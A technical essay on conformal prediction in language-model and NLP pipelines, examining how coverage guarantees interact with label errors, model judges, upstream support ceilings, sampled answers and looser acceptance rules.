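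Coverage of 100% on Twitter means only that the system accepted all 500 tweets. The accepted outputs are therefore exactly as accurate as the pipeline's outputs on tweets in general, which could be any figure. Kotte doesn't report that accuracy, but name finders of that generation did poorly on this collection. *ELLEN* (2024) reports an F1 score of 55% for a model trained on WNUT-17 and 44% for GPT-4 without training examples. F1 combines the share of tagged names that are right with the share of real names that the program finds. Kotte's name finder learned from news text, so it is unlikely to have been near perfect on tweets. It was clearly less confident on them, because coverage under separate calibration fell to 64.8%, but the shared threshold was loose enough to accept the low-confidence outputs too.

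### Results that do not fit the theorem

Several of Kotte's measurements conflict with the theory even if the event is only about confidence.

| Measurement | Result | What theory predicts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PASC, α = 0.1 | 96.4% | 90% to 90.1% without ties |
| PASC, α = 0.2 | 76.6% | At least 80% |
| Bonferroni with a tuned split of α, α = 0.1 | 83.4% | At least 90% |
| Name finder alone, α = 0.1 | 86.0% | About 90%, and 90.2% after reshuffling |

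Tied scores could explain the excess in the first row, which was the same at α = 0.05. The two thresholds are the 901st and 951st smallest of the 1,000 maxima, so at least 51 calibration sentences would have to share one score. Kotte saw something similar in an earlier version of the pipeline, whose last component extracted relations between entities. Many short sentences contain no relation, so that component's score stayed near a constant, and Kotte replaced the component with the type classifier. Some scores may still have clustered after the change. PASC's coverage was 93.4% with both 200 and 500 calibration sentences, and it did not vary across five resamplings at either size.

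The spread of zero also suggests that the test sentences stayed the same, although Kotte writes that each resampling drew new test sentences as well as new calibration sentences. Even with a fixed threshold, coverage on fresh samples of 500 test sentences would vary by about 0.8 points around 96.4%.

Ties can only raise coverage, so they can't explain the three shortfalls. The most likely explanation is that the calibration and test sentences differ. Kotte pooled the name finder's 1,000 calibration scores and 500 test scores, reshuffled them 200 times into new groups of the same sizes, and measured coverage each time. Coverage averaged 90.2%, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points, while the original split gave 86.0%. At a target of 95%, coverage averaged 95.0% after reshuffling, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points, and the original split gave 90.6%, more than three standard deviations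 lower.

Kotte takes the reshuffled averages as confirmation that the code is right, and they do support that. But reshuffling makes the calibration and test sentences exchangeable whatever the data look like, so these averages can't show whether the sentences were exchangeable in the original split. Comparing the original split with the reshuffled ones does test this, and at 95% the original is far outside their usual range. The name finder was less confident on the test sentences than on the calibration sentences, perhaps because the two sets came from different parts of the collection.

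The same mismatch may explain most of the tuned Bonferroni result. That variant gave 0.09 of the total α of 0.1 to the name finder and 0.005 to each of the other components, so it relied most on the component whose coverage fell short. If the search for the best split used the calibration cases, that would have weakened the guarantee further. A higher α lowers the threshold and makes acceptance stricter, and the theorem's lower bound holds at every α, so Kotte's suggestion that thresholds become very loose at high α does not explain the 76.6%. Chance may account for part of this gap, since 500 test sentences leave a margin of error of a few points.

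These problems don't affect the theorem, whose proof is short and sound, but they make the experiments weak evidence for how PASC behaves when its assumptions hold. There is even less evidence for how it behaves when those assumptions fail. Kotte describes a stress test that corrupted the early components and reports that PASC degraded more gracefully than the other methods, but gives no numbers.

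### A test with wrong reference answers

Kotte's other checks don't show whether the reference answers matter. In one, Kotte set the name finder's threshold using the linking program's scores, and the name finder's coverage fell to 56.6%. This shows that a threshold must come from the scores of the component it is applied to. The coverage is the same for all three values of α, which again suggests ties unless Kotte ran the check only once. In another check, Kotte traced 200 outputs and confirmed that the maximum was below the threshold exactly when all three scores were. The method is based on this identity, so only a programming error could have made the check fail.

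A more direct test, which comes from none of the papers discussed here, is to make the reference answers wrong on purpose.

1. Calibrate as usual and freeze the threshold.
2. In the test cases only, replace every reference answer with a wrong one, drawn at random from the other possible answers.
3. Measure coverage again. If it doesn't move, the acceptance event does not depend on the truth.

If an event depends on the reference answer, replacing that answer with a random wrong one should sharply reduce coverage. Suppose the type classifier's sets contain 1.083 of the 18 types on average and include the right one 90% of the time. They then contain 0.183 wrong types on average, so the probability that a set contains a random one of the 17 wrong types is 0.183/17, or about 1%. Coverage should therefore fall from 90% to about 1%. With the scores that Kotte describes, it would stay at 96.4%,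 because the calculation doesn't use the reference answers.

The calibration references have to stay unscrambled. If an engineer scrambles them too, the wrong answers in the calibration and test cases are exchangeable. The threshold rises, the sets grow, and coverage returns to at least 90%. An engineer who looked only at coverage would then wrongly conclude that the references made no difference.

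The test needs a second half when a language model judges whether an answer is right. This judge usually sees the question, the system's answer and a reference answer. Given a wrong reference, it should reject right answers and also accept wrong answers that match the reference. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) ran both halves with thirteen judges and four sets of questions. On the science questions, GPT-4o's verdicts were consistent with the original references 98.5% of the time, but with randomly swapped ones only 49.8% of the time. For GPT-5 the figures were 97.6% and 95.3%. Most of the drop came from judges rejecting answers that matched the swapped reference. The drop almost vanished when the swapped reference agreed with the judge's own beliefs. An acceptance event that uses a judge like GPT-4o therefore depends partly on those beliefs.

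Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Judges Follow the Reference*, found the opposite problem in judges that check AI agents' commands, for example whether an agent entered the right vehicle number. In one experiment they moved the source of the right value past the point where the judge's input was cut off, but left a wrong value in the input. AUROC, the probability that a judge scores a right value above a wrong one, fell from between 92% and 100% to between 40% and 49% for the four judges, where guessing gives 50%. A judge may have memorized facts about a famous goalkeeper but can't have memorized a vehicle number, which probably explains why one group of judges relied on memory and the other relied on the text. Three of the four judges recovered when they received the full history, and the fourth was not included in that comparison.

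### When the reference answer is wrong

Whether an event passes the test depends on the reference answers, which also contain mistakes. In *CleanCoNLL*, Rücker and Akbik (2023) rechecked the news collection that Kotte used and changed 7.0% of its labels. In the test portion they changed 9.4%, which affected 14.2% of the sentences. For instance, the original annotators had labelled the company William Hill as a person. Rücker and Akbik found that 47% of a leading name finder's apparent errors were correct predictions marked wrong because of mistakes in the old labels. With the corrected labels, this share fell to 6%.

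Some labels are a matter of convention. *Detecting Label Errors in Token Classification Data* (2022) gives an example in which the label for "China" is corrected from "person" to "location". Rücker and Akbik label country names as organisations when they stand for a national football team. They also label named airports as organisations, but admit that a human reader might see a location in "the flight to Atlanta". An engineer has to settle such questions before "correct" has a definite meaning.

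Errors in the reference answers limit what a coverage figure implies about the truth. If 5% of the reference answers are wrong, coverage of the correct answers can differ from measured coverage by at most 5 percentage points. With 90% measured coverage, coverage of the correct answers is between 85% and 95%, depending on the kind of mistake in the reference answers.

If the annotators' mistakes are random slips and the prediction sets almost never contain the resulting wrong labels, the 5% of cases with wrong labels count as misses. The measured 90% must then come from the other 95% of cases, where the sets contain the right answer 0.90/0.95 = 94.7% of the time. Because the slips are random, the sets contain the right answer at the same rate overall. The slips make the calibration scores look worse, which raises the threshold and enlarges the sets. If the annotators instead make the same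 mistakes as the program, such as reading "William Hill" as a person, those cases count as covered. Shared mistakes then account for 5 points of the measured 90%, and the sets contain the right answer only 85% of the time.

In *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise*, Einbinder, Bates and colleagues (2022) found mostly the harmless kind of label error. They calibrated an image classifier on labels from a single annotator, who disagreed with the majority of about 50 annotators on roughly 5% of the images. With a target of 90%, the sets contained the majority's label about 93% of the time. In a simulation with ten classes and 5% of labels changed at random, coverage rose to around 94%, close to the 94.7% calculated above. Coverage fell below the target when the mistakes always turned a rare class into the most common one. They note that medical data can have this pattern if annotators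 mark a few abnormal scans as normal. They also prove that for any kind of label error, some score function makes coverage of the right answers fall.

They conclude that most users needn't correct for label errors. That is reasonable for random slips, but less so for names, where the text can mislead both annotators and programs. A cautious engineer who knows that at most 5% of references are wrong can calibrate for 95% coverage to be sure of 90%, but the prediction sets will be larger. If the error rate is known, a more precise correction is possible. *Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels* (2025) shows how to recover the threshold that clean labels would have given. The method assumes that, for a given true label, the chance of a mistake doesn't depend on the input. "William Hill" breaks that assumption, because a company with a person's name is much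 more likely to be mislabeled than one called Microsoft.

### When a model supplies the labels

For long or open-ended outputs, engineers often let a model judge provide the labels for calibration or testing. "Correct" then means "the judge agrees". Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, give the relation between the two. If the true failure rate is R, the judge catches a share TPR of the wrong answers and it wrongly flags a share FPR of the right ones, then

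judged failure rate = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × R.

If a judge catches 60% of wrong answers and flags 2% of right ones, a true failure rate of 10% is measured as 0.02 + 0.58 × 0.10 = 7.8%, so a system that exceeds an 8% limit would seem to meet it. An engineer who knows the judge's two rates can calculate the true failure rate from the measured one. Feng and colleagues estimate the two rates from a small set of human-labelled cases and add a safety margin for estimation error. Their procedure tests whether the true failure rate is below a limit, and it keeps the probability of wrongly certifying a bad system below a chosen level.

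Judge errors of this size are common. *Averaging Bias* (2026) compared judges with a human annotator who marked whether each of 492 summary sentences was faithful to its source. The best judge, Qwen3-32B, disagreed with the annotator on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the data set, and the weakest disagreed on up to 29%. The annotator can also be wrong, and *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) notes that judge error rates estimated from human labels measure agreement with the humans, so the humans' mistakes carry over into the correction.

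*CascadeFilter* (He, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explicitly defines its guarantee relative to another model's answers. The system answers yes-or-no questions about large collections of documents, such as whether a review complains about waiting times. A small model first reads short extracts and then, if it is unsure, the whole document. If it is still unsure, the document goes to GPT-5.5, which the paper calls the oracle. The system is meant to agree with the oracle on at least 90% of documents, with a probability of at least 95% over the choice of calibration sample. The oracle's answers count as right by definition, even if they are wrong.

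To translate agreement into accuracy, He and colleagues subtract the share Δ of documents on which the oracle is wrong:

accuracy ≥ agreement with the oracle − Δ.

If the oracle errs on 5% of documents, the 90% guarantee becomes 85%. The measured difference over 13 tasks was much smaller, with average agreement with the oracle at 94.1% and average accuracy on the benchmark labels at 93.8%. But a small difference doesn't prove that the oracle is rarely wrong, because errors can cancel. Suppose the oracle is wrong on 50 of 1,000 documents, and the system disagrees with it on 60, including 24 of those 50. On a yes-or-no question, disagreeing with a wrong answer means being right. The system is therefore wrong on the other 36 disagreements and on the 26 oracle mistakes it repeats, 62 in all. Agreement is 94.0% and accuracy 93.8%, even though the oracle is wrong 5% of the time. He et al. accordingly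 say that they have shown by measurement, but not proved, that they meet the accuracy target.

The benchmark labels also have limits. Three other language models labelled the restaurant and shop reviews, and He and colleagues kept only the cases on which all three agreed. On a sample of 1,000, these labels matched human ones 98.5% of the time, but the selection removed ambiguous cases and made the task easier. Even the guarantee about the oracle looks doubtful on one task, finding conversations that ended in a cancelled booking. Agreement fell below 90% for 6 of 20 calibration samples, whereas a 5% failure rate would produce about one. He and colleagues say they need the detailed logs to find out why.

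Calibrating against the truth instead of the oracle's answers would not be enough to guarantee accuracy. By that standard the oracle can also be wrong, so sending it a difficult document would no longer be safe by definition. He and colleagues write that the system would need a fallback with its own guarantee, or the option of giving no answer.

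## The ceiling set by what upstream components pass on

Even with perfect reference answers, a calibration step can't return an answer that an earlier component has left out. If "Charlotte" refers to Charlotte Reed but is tagged as a place, and the linking program passes on only five towns and cities of that name, the final set will not include Charlotte Reed at any threshold.

The support rate, π, is the share of inputs for which the right answer is among the candidates that upstream components pass on. If the final set can contain only these candidates, its coverage can't exceed π, because whenever the set contains the right answer, the candidate list does too. This limit doesn't depend on α, so it is the same whether a user asks for 90% or 99% coverage.

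Coverage is also a product:

coverage = π × (share of supported inputs for which the final set keeps the right answer).

With 70% support and 95% correct selection, coverage is 0.70 × 0.95 = 66.5%. Better selection can add at most 3.5 points, because a system that returns every candidate covers 70%. The support rate, π, can also be a product of success rates at earlier stages. If the name finder is right for 90% of names, and the linking program's search finds the right entry for 80% of those and none of the others, π is 0.90 × 0.80 = 72%.

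The coverage theorem for split conformal prediction still holds when an upstream component leaves the right answer off the candidate list. In the textbook version, the candidates are all possible answers, so an infinite threshold returns the right one along with the rest. Here, an infinite threshold returns only the answers on the list. Engineers still have to score reference answers that are missing from the list, and they usually assign them a score of infinity. Suppose 300 of 1,000 calibration cases have this score and α is 0.1. The threshold is the 901st smallest score, which is one of the 300, so the system returns every candidate on the list. The reference answer for a new case scores at or below the threshold, as the theorem guarantees, but the system can't return that answer if it isn't on the list.

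### What a later component can work out

A later component that can output any answer isn't restricted to the list. For example, the type classifier could learn that the name finder often mistakes people named Charlotte for cities, and output "person" when the tag is "location". But if it receives only the upstream output, it is still limited by the information in that output.

Suppose a stream contains two sentences. "Charlotte will chair the meeting on Monday" appears 40% of the time, and the right type is "person". "Heavy rain fell in Charlotte on Monday" appears the other 60%, and the right type is "city". Anyone who reads the sentences can give the right type every time, but the name finder passes on the same output for both, the name "Charlotte" and the tag "location". A classifier that sees only this output can be right at most 60% of the time, which it achieves by always answering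 "city".

For the general case, let X be the original input, Y the right answer and Z the upstream output. For any rule g that turns Z into an answer,

P(g(Z) = Y) = Σ_z P(Z = z) P(Y = g(z) | Z = z) ≤ Σ_z P(Z = z) max_y P(Y = y | Z = z).

The right-hand side is the accuracy of the best guess from Z, which is 60% in the example. Randomising doesn't help, because a random rule's accuracy is an average of the accuracies of fixed rules. The best guess from X is at least as accurate as the best guess from Z, since anyone who has X can run the upstream component and then apply g.

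Information theory has a more general version, the data-processing inequality. The mutual information I(Y; X) is the number of bits by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y, and the inequality states that

I(Y; g(Z)) ≤ I(Y; Z) ≤ I(Y; X).

In the example, the sentence carries 0.97 bits about the right type and the name finder's output carries none.

An upstream error can leave information intact. If the name finder swapped "person" and "location" every time, all of these tags would be wrong, but a later component could swap them back. Information is lost when inputs with different right answers produce the same output. The limit on guessing applies only to single answers, since a set containing both "person" and "city" would cover every case in the example. However, a set drawn from the linking program's five places still can't include Charlotte Reed.

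A classifier can exceed the 60% if it receives the sentence as well as the tag, because the words "will chair the meeting" indicate a person. An independent source, such as a list of who attended Monday's meeting, can also help it exceed 60%. Both add information about the particular input, and the new limit is the accuracy of the best guess from everything the classifier receives. General knowledge doesn't raise the limit, because even a larger classifier that has learned every city in the world is still a rule g applied to Z, which the proof already covers.

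A language model's internal states are a less obvious source of extra information. In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Wang, Kuang and colleagues (2026) score sampled answers partly by how much the question raises an answer's probability at each layer of the model. They compared this score with scores computed only from the outputs, using the same samples. One test used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, with a permitted miss rate of 30%. Misses fell from 21.5% with the better of the output-based scores to 19.2%, and the average set shrank from 2.30 answers to 1.98. The internal states helped to choose among the samples but could not help when none of them was right. The method assigns an infinite score to calibration questions with no correct sample.

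### Fifty samples per question

Open-ended questions have no complete list of candidate answers, so many systems sample a limited number of answers from a language model and choose among them. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (Azizi, 2026) measures the resulting ceiling with a method called CAELUM.

1. The model writes five clarifications of the question. These are rewordings or, for an ambiguous question, more specific versions.
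2. It answers each clarification ten times, which gives 50 answers.
3. A program groups answers with similar meanings. It takes the first ungrouped answer, adds every ungrouped answer that is similar enough to it, and repeats until none is left.
4. The program ranks the groups by size. On calibration questions, the score is the share of the 50 answers in groups ranked above the one that matches the reference answer. If no group matches, the score is 1.
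5. It divides each score by a weight that grows with the disagreement among the answers, and sets a threshold by split conformal prediction.
6. For a new question, it multiplies the threshold by that question's weight. It returns each group for which the groups ranked above it hold no more than this share of the answers.

The weight has separate terms for disagreement between clarifications, which may indicate an ambiguous question, and disagreement within them, which may indicate that the model doesn't know the answer. CAELUM tunes the balance between the two terms to keep the sets small, but the average set held about 2.21 groups with or without the second term.

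One question was which European city has the Museum of Bags and Purses. The reference answer is Amsterdam, but 36 of the 50 sampled answers gave Antwerp and 14 gave Madrid. CAELUM returned both cities and had no other sampled answers to add.

Azizi tested three models on six collections of questions, with a coverage target of 90%. Coverage equaled the support rate in 16 of the 18 pairs of model and collection, and the table gives the support rate separately for the other two.

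| Questions | Qwen3-8B | Ministral-3-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA | 81.1% | 81.1% | 67.8% |
| OpenNQ | 70.0% | 73.3% | 55.6% |
| AmbigQA | 66.7% | 73.3% | 63.3% |
| PopQA | 53.3% | 48.7% | 37.3% |
| SimpleQA | 36.7% | 34.0% | 20.7% |
| AmbigInst | 93.5% (support 100%) | 85.9% (support 88.0%) | 93.5% |

Only two pairs reached the target, both on AmbigInst, a set of synthetic instructions on which support is high. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions chosen to be hard for GPT-4, Qwen3-8B covered 36.7%. About 63% of the questions had no matching group, so the 90% position among the calibration scores fell well within the unmatched questions, and the resulting threshold excluded almost nothing. In a check on 30 pairs without the second weight term, 97.7% of the sets contained every group. Such sets can still look precise because they contain few groups. Qwen3-8B's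 sets on SimpleQA averaged 1.77 groups because the model often repeated the same wrong answer.

A larger model raised the ceiling modestly. With fresh samples for all 2,104 questions, the match rate rose from 61.1% for Qwen3-8B to 66.0% for Qwen3-32B. The gain was 13.5 points on AmbigQA but 1.6 on SimpleQA, and the larger model did slightly worse on AmbigInst. The leading models of late 2026 are far more capable than these and should have higher support rates, but the inequality applies to them too.

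### Predicting which questions have support

If the support rate is low overall, a system might still make a useful promise about the questions it can probably answer. Azizi trains a classifier that reads a question before the model answers it and predicts whether the right answer will be among the samples. The engineer then calibrates only on questions that the classifier accepts. Let ρ be the share of accepted questions whose right answer is missing from the samples after all. For accepted questions, the theorem gives

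1 − α − ρ ≤ coverage ≤ 1 − ρ.

The upper bound is again the ceiling, 1 − ρ, because that is the support rate among accepted questions. At least 1 − α of the accepted questions have scores at or below the threshold, by the usual ranking argument. The right answer may be missing for some of these, but they make up at most ρ of the accepted questions, which gives a lower bound of 1 − α − ρ. If ρ is greater than α, no threshold can reach the target.

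In an audit of 30 pairs of models and question sets, Azizi reports the average ρ for three classifier cut-offs. The last column gives the theorem's result for these averages with α = 0.1.

| Cut-off | Questions accepted | ρ | Possible coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 96.6% | 32.9% | 57.1% to 67.1% |
| 0.5 | 57.8% | 26.5% | 63.5% to 73.5% |
| 0.7 | 19.2% | 16.1% | 73.9% to 83.9% |

The strictest cut-off rejects four out of five questions and still can't reach 90% coverage. In a separate experiment, measured coverage was 74% on accepted questions and 65% on all questions. Coverage was higher on accepted questions because the classifier picked out easier ones, not because it improved any answers. The 74% is also somewhat inflated because it excludes 42 of 120 evaluations, in which the classifier had done badly on the calibration labels or had only one kind of label to learn from.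 Azizi notes that the theorem doesn't apply after such a selection.

Support is easier to predict after the answers have been sampled. A second detector, which uses features such as the sizes of the two largest answer groups and the share of refusals, ranked a question without support above one with support 78% of the time, compared with 65% for a classifier that used only the question. When the detector's score is high, the system adds a label meaning "the right answer isn't here" to the set. It added this label for 45.9% of questions, and the label was correct for 56.9% of them.

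If a correct label counts as a success, coverage is 92.4%, above the target. The sets contained the right answer for only 65.2% of questions. For another 27.2%, the system had no right answer and added the label. The label is useful to someone who will look elsewhere for an answer, but it does not change π.

### The lowest miss rate a user can ask for

Coverage can't exceed π, so the miss rate can't fall below 1−π. In *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) estimate this floor from the calibration data so that users know which values of α are realistic. They sample 20 answers per question and count the question as a failure if none matches the reference answer. For n calibration questions, they give the minimum achievable risk as failures/(n+1) and state that their guarantee holds for any α at or above it.

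Their threshold rule needs slightly more than this. It is the conformal risk control rule, with a loss of 1 when the set contains no right answer. Even if the sets contain all the samples, the average calibration loss is failures/n, so the smallest possible left-hand side of the rule is

(n/(n+1)) × (failures/n) + 1/(n+1) = (failures + 1)/(n+1).

With 150 failures among 500 questions, the stated floor is 150/501, or 29.94%, but the rule needs an α of at least 151/501, or 30.14%. An α of 30% therefore meets the stated condition, but no threshold satisfies the rule. Split conformal prediction gives the same result, because the threshold would be the score at position ⌈501 × 0.7⌉ = 351 and only 350 questions have a finite score. Li and colleagues write that they count the new question's unknown loss as 1, but their formula leaves it out. Wang and colleagues state the same floor. The omission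 makes the floor too low by 0.2 percentage points with 500 questions and by 5 points with 19.

A more serious difficulty is that the number of failures varies from one calibration set to another. Suppose the true failure rate is 32% and the user asks for a miss rate of 31%, which is impossible with these samples. Roughly 30% of calibration sets of 500 questions contain 154 failures or fewer, and these pass even the corrected check, since 155/501 is 30.9%. The theorem of Li and colleagues would then guarantee a miss rate of at most 31% when the true one is at least 32%. Their proof needs the further assumption that the full list of samples meets the target in the whole population. An engineer can't verify this exactly, so it is safer to choose an α well above the measured floor.

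The experiments used five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and six sets of questions. Coverage typically fell short of the target when α was below the floor, and stayed close to the target or above it otherwise. The floor is therefore a useful guide, though not an exact one.

Drawing more samples reduces the share of questions with no right answer among the samples, but each additional sample helps less. If each sample for a question independently has probability p of being right, all K samples are wrong with probability (1−p)^K. Suppose p is 0.5 for 60% of questions, 0.05 for 20% and zero for the remaining 20%. The share with no right answer among the samples is then 37% with 5 samples, 27% with 20 and 22% with 50. It cannot fall below 20%, because the model never produces a right answer for the last group.

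Li and colleagues found diminishing returns of this kind, and so did Azizi. Going from 5 to 50 samples raised the match rate by 3.0 to 13.8 points in the 26 pairs that started below 90%. On PopQA, whose questions cover both famous and obscure subjects, the highest match rate with 50 samples was 57.2%. Much of the remaining gap is probably due to facts that these models haven't learned, although the experiments can't prove this.

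### Missing answers and discarded answers

A miss has two possible causes: none of the samples was right, or one was right and the selection step removed it. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MiRD*, control the two risks separately. If f is the probability of a sampling failure and s is the probability that selection removes every right answer when there is at least one, then

miss rate = f + (1 − f) × s.

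With f = 30% and s = 5%, the miss rate is 33.5%, which matches the 66.5% coverage from the product form. Adding the two risks would give 35%, which is too high because selection can't remove a right answer that was already missing.

Hu and colleagues bound f with (failures + 1)/(n + 1), which includes the 1 that the other papers leave out of their floor. They correctly state that the average of this number over calibration sets is at least f, so it can be below f for a single calibration set. If selection keeps s at or below α, the miss rate is at most α + (1 − α) × f.

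It is harder to decide how to handle calibration questions that have no correct sample. An earlier method, ConU, assumes that every question has one. Hu and colleagues object to dropping the failures, because the remaining questions no longer represent the whole stream. They keep all the questions and score the reference answer, even when the model never produced it. This requires the additional assumption that these scores are exchangeable with the score of the best correct sample on a new question, which is doubtful if the failures are harder questions. They also offer a simpler argument for the score they use, which is one minus the share of samples that agree with an answer. A reference answer that no sample matches gets the worst score, 1, so keeping the failures can only raise the threshold and enlarge the sets.

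Keeping the failures therefore makes selection cautious, but it can also prevent selection from removing any samples. If 30% of calibration questions have a score of 1 and α is 5%, the threshold is 1 and the system returns every sample, as CAELUM nearly always did. Dropping the failures avoids this. Azizi proves that a threshold calculated from supported questions alone keeps the right answer for at least 1−α of new supported questions, if supported questions are exchangeable with each other. The same reasoning justifies calibrating each known group separately. Coverage over all questions is then at least π(1−α), so dropping failures is sound as long as the engineer also reports π.

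The value of π depends on what counts as a match. Hu and colleagues sampled five answers per TriviaQA question from the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA 3.1. When a correct answer needed a similarity of at least 0.5 to the reference answer, 1.1% of questions had no correct sample. Raising the threshold to 0.7 increased this to 13.5%. Under a different rule, based on whether two answers imply each other, the figure was 17.8% for this model and 6.9% for the 70-billion-parameter version. In one of Azizi's tests, switching the program that measures similarity raised the match rate on PopQA from 53.6% to 100%, because the new program treated all the answers as alike.

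Measured support can be too high or too low. Azizi had a language model recheck 4,118 cases without a match, and the model found 168 matches that the original rule had missed. A second model agreed with only 73. Neither model checked the cases that the original rule had accepted, so the share of true answers among the samples could be lower than the reported support rate.

### Search results as candidates

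Retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches a collection of documents and a language model answers from the passages it finds, has the same ceiling. If the search doesn't find a passage that supports a claim, no later step can select one. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jenkins and Cardei, 2026) describes a system that returns two sets of passages for each claim, one meant to support it and one meant to refute it. A language model trained to compare texts gives each passage a probability of supporting the claim and a probability of contradicting it, and split conformal prediction sets a threshold for each side. The supporting set is guaranteed to contain at least one truly supporting passage with probability 1−α, provided that the search found one. The refuting set has a matching guarantee.

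On VitaminC, a collection of claims with labelled passages from Wikipedia, coverage was 92.1% for the supporting sets and 92.9% for the refuting sets, against a target of 90%. But Jenkins and Cardei placed the labelled evidence in the pool of passages themselves and measured each side only on claims that had such evidence. This guaranteed a support rate of 100%, so the results measure only selection.

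In a small test with a real search, a keyword search picked 8 passages from 15,000 for each of 60 questions, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model wrote answers and split them into 194 claims. The search found no supporting passage for 176 of these claims. For 17 of the other 18, the passages selected as support included a correct one. Selection was therefore correct for 94% of the claims for which the search had found support, but only 9% of all claims ended up with a supporting passage.

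The low figure reflects the kind of claims tested as well as poor search. Of the 194 claims, 170 were remarks about missing context, the kind a model makes when the passages don't answer the question. A document collection is unlikely to contain support for those. The test shows how the two factors multiply, but it is a poor measure of how well keyword search works.

The system also failed to detect missing evidence. The search found neither supporting nor refuting passages for 142 claims, yet the system labelled every one "supported" or "refuted". The calibrated threshold partly explains this. To cover 90% of the VitaminC claims, it accepted any passage with a support probability of at least 8.2%, and at least one of eight irrelevant passages may easily reach that. The low threshold was right for pools that always contained evidence, because it had to accept genuine evidence with low scores.

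Retrieval limits the evidence more strictly than it limits the answer. If the search finds nothing about the Museum of Bags and Purses, a language model may still correctly answer that it is in Amsterdam, using what it learned in training. That training is then the independent source that raises the limit on accuracy, but the supporting set still has no passage that a reader could check.

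## Ways of widening the acceptance rule and what each costs

When a system falls short of its coverage target, an engineer can widen the acceptance rule so that more outcomes count as successes, without changing the model. The engineer can raise the score threshold so that the sets grow, loosen the criterion for matching a candidate to the reference answer, or add an element that stands for every answer the system hasn't listed.

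Suppose a language model answers 100 questions ten times each, and a program groups each question's answers by meaning and ranks the groups by size. A careful grader finds that the top-ranked answer is right for 60 questions, a lower-ranked answer is right for another 20, and none of the answers is right for the last 20. The table applies five rules to these answers.

| What counts as success | Reported successes | Right top answers |
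| --- | --- | --- |
| The top answer is right | 60 | 60 |
| A set of 1.4 answers on average contains the right one | 72 | 60 |
| The set of all sampled answers, 2.5 on average, contains the right one | 80 | 60 |
| As above, or the set contains an answer that shares a word with the right one | 87 | 60 |
| As above, or the set contains the label "anything else" | 95 | 60 |

Under the fourth rule, the system accepts "Charlotte Brown" as a match for Charlotte Reed. Under the fifth, it adds the label to 20 sets, 8 of which would otherwise have failed. All five figures are accurate, and an engineer could calibrate a probability for any of them.

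### Larger sets

With s(x, y) as the nonconformity score of answer y for input x, the set at threshold λ is

C_λ(x) = {y : s(x, y) ≤ λ}.

Raising λ can therefore turn misses into successes but not the reverse, though it also makes the sets larger. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) explains that users compare conformal methods by how small their sets are, rather than by accuracy, the usual measure of a model's performance, because these methods guarantee their success rate in advance.

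The number of candidate answers can rise steeply with each extra point of coverage. Fisch, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Conformal Prediction via Cascaded Inference with Expanded Admission*, tested a system that searches Wikipedia passages for short answers to questions. With a coverage target of 60%, the average set held 128 answers. It held 228 at 70%, 454 at 80% and 1,246 at 90%, which is more than most people would read for one question.

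When there are fewer possible answers, the sets can stay small even if the model is poor. *MRC-Net* describes a classifier that names plant diseases from photographs. On PlantDoc, a collection of photographs taken in natural scenes, its top answer was right only 38.9% of the time, but its sets included the right disease 90.8% of the time and contained 2.68 diseases on average. Such a set is very useful to a gardener who can rule out the wrong diseases, but a sprayer that treats the plant for the top-ranked disease is still wrong 61% of the time.

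Larger sets can also mislead by including implausible labels. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared the sets for images of cervical cells with the labels that several experts had given each image. The sets reliably contained the true class, but they often also contained classes that the experts considered unlikely, which coverage doesn't measure.

### A looser match

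Many questions have more than one good answer. Fisch and colleagues give the example of the claim "Michael Collins took part in the Apollo mission to the moon", which any of three Wikipedia articles could support. If the annotator picked one of them as the reference, ordinary conformal prediction has to return that article, even if the set already contains another that supports the claim. Most later work on looser matching grew out of their solution, expanded admission.

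1. The engineer writes an admission function g(x, y, y′), which is 1 if y′ is acceptable in place of the reference answer y for input x, and 0 otherwise. The reference itself always counts as acceptable.
2. For each calibration case, a program scores all the acceptable answers and keeps the lowest score:

   s_min(x, y) = min{s(x, y′) : g(x, y, y′) = 1}.

3. The engineer sets the threshold from these lowest scores, as in ordinary split conformal prediction.

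The set for a new input then contains at least one acceptable answer with probability at least 1−α. The ranking argument applies to the lowest scores, and if the new case's lowest score is at or below the threshold, the answer with that score is in the set. This method keeps the lowest score because one acceptable answer is enough, whereas Kotte's keeps the highest because every component has to pass.

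The lowest score can't exceed the reference answer's score, so the new threshold is no higher than the old one, and the sets are no larger. In the Wikipedia experiment, sets calibrated the ordinary way for 90% coverage contained an acceptable answer 98% of the time. An engineer could keep those sets and report 98%. Fisch and colleagues instead recalibrated to 90% without changing the model, which cut the average set from 1,246 answers to 198. For sentences that support or refute a claim, the same method cut the average from 13.8 to 4.0.

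Their theory assumes that every answer the function admits is acceptable. Without this assumption, the guarantee still holds for the event the function defines, but that event may have little to do with whether an answer is true. *Conformal Generative Modeling with Improved Sample Efficiency through Sequential Greedy Filtering* (2024), which applies the same idea to sampled outputs, explicitly places no conditions on the function. A function that always returned 1 would therefore be valid, and every non-empty set would count as a success.

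*Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) applies admission functions to language models. The system samples one answer at a time, rejects it if it is too similar to an earlier one or its estimated quality is too low, and stops when its confidence in the set is high enough. Calibration chooses the thresholds for similarity, quality and confidence so that, for most draws of the calibration data, the set contains at least one "good enough" answer at the chosen rate. For chest X-rays, the admission function compares the findings in each generated report with those of an expert radiologist. In the paper's illustration, a report that wrongly includes an edema (a build-up of fluid) fails.

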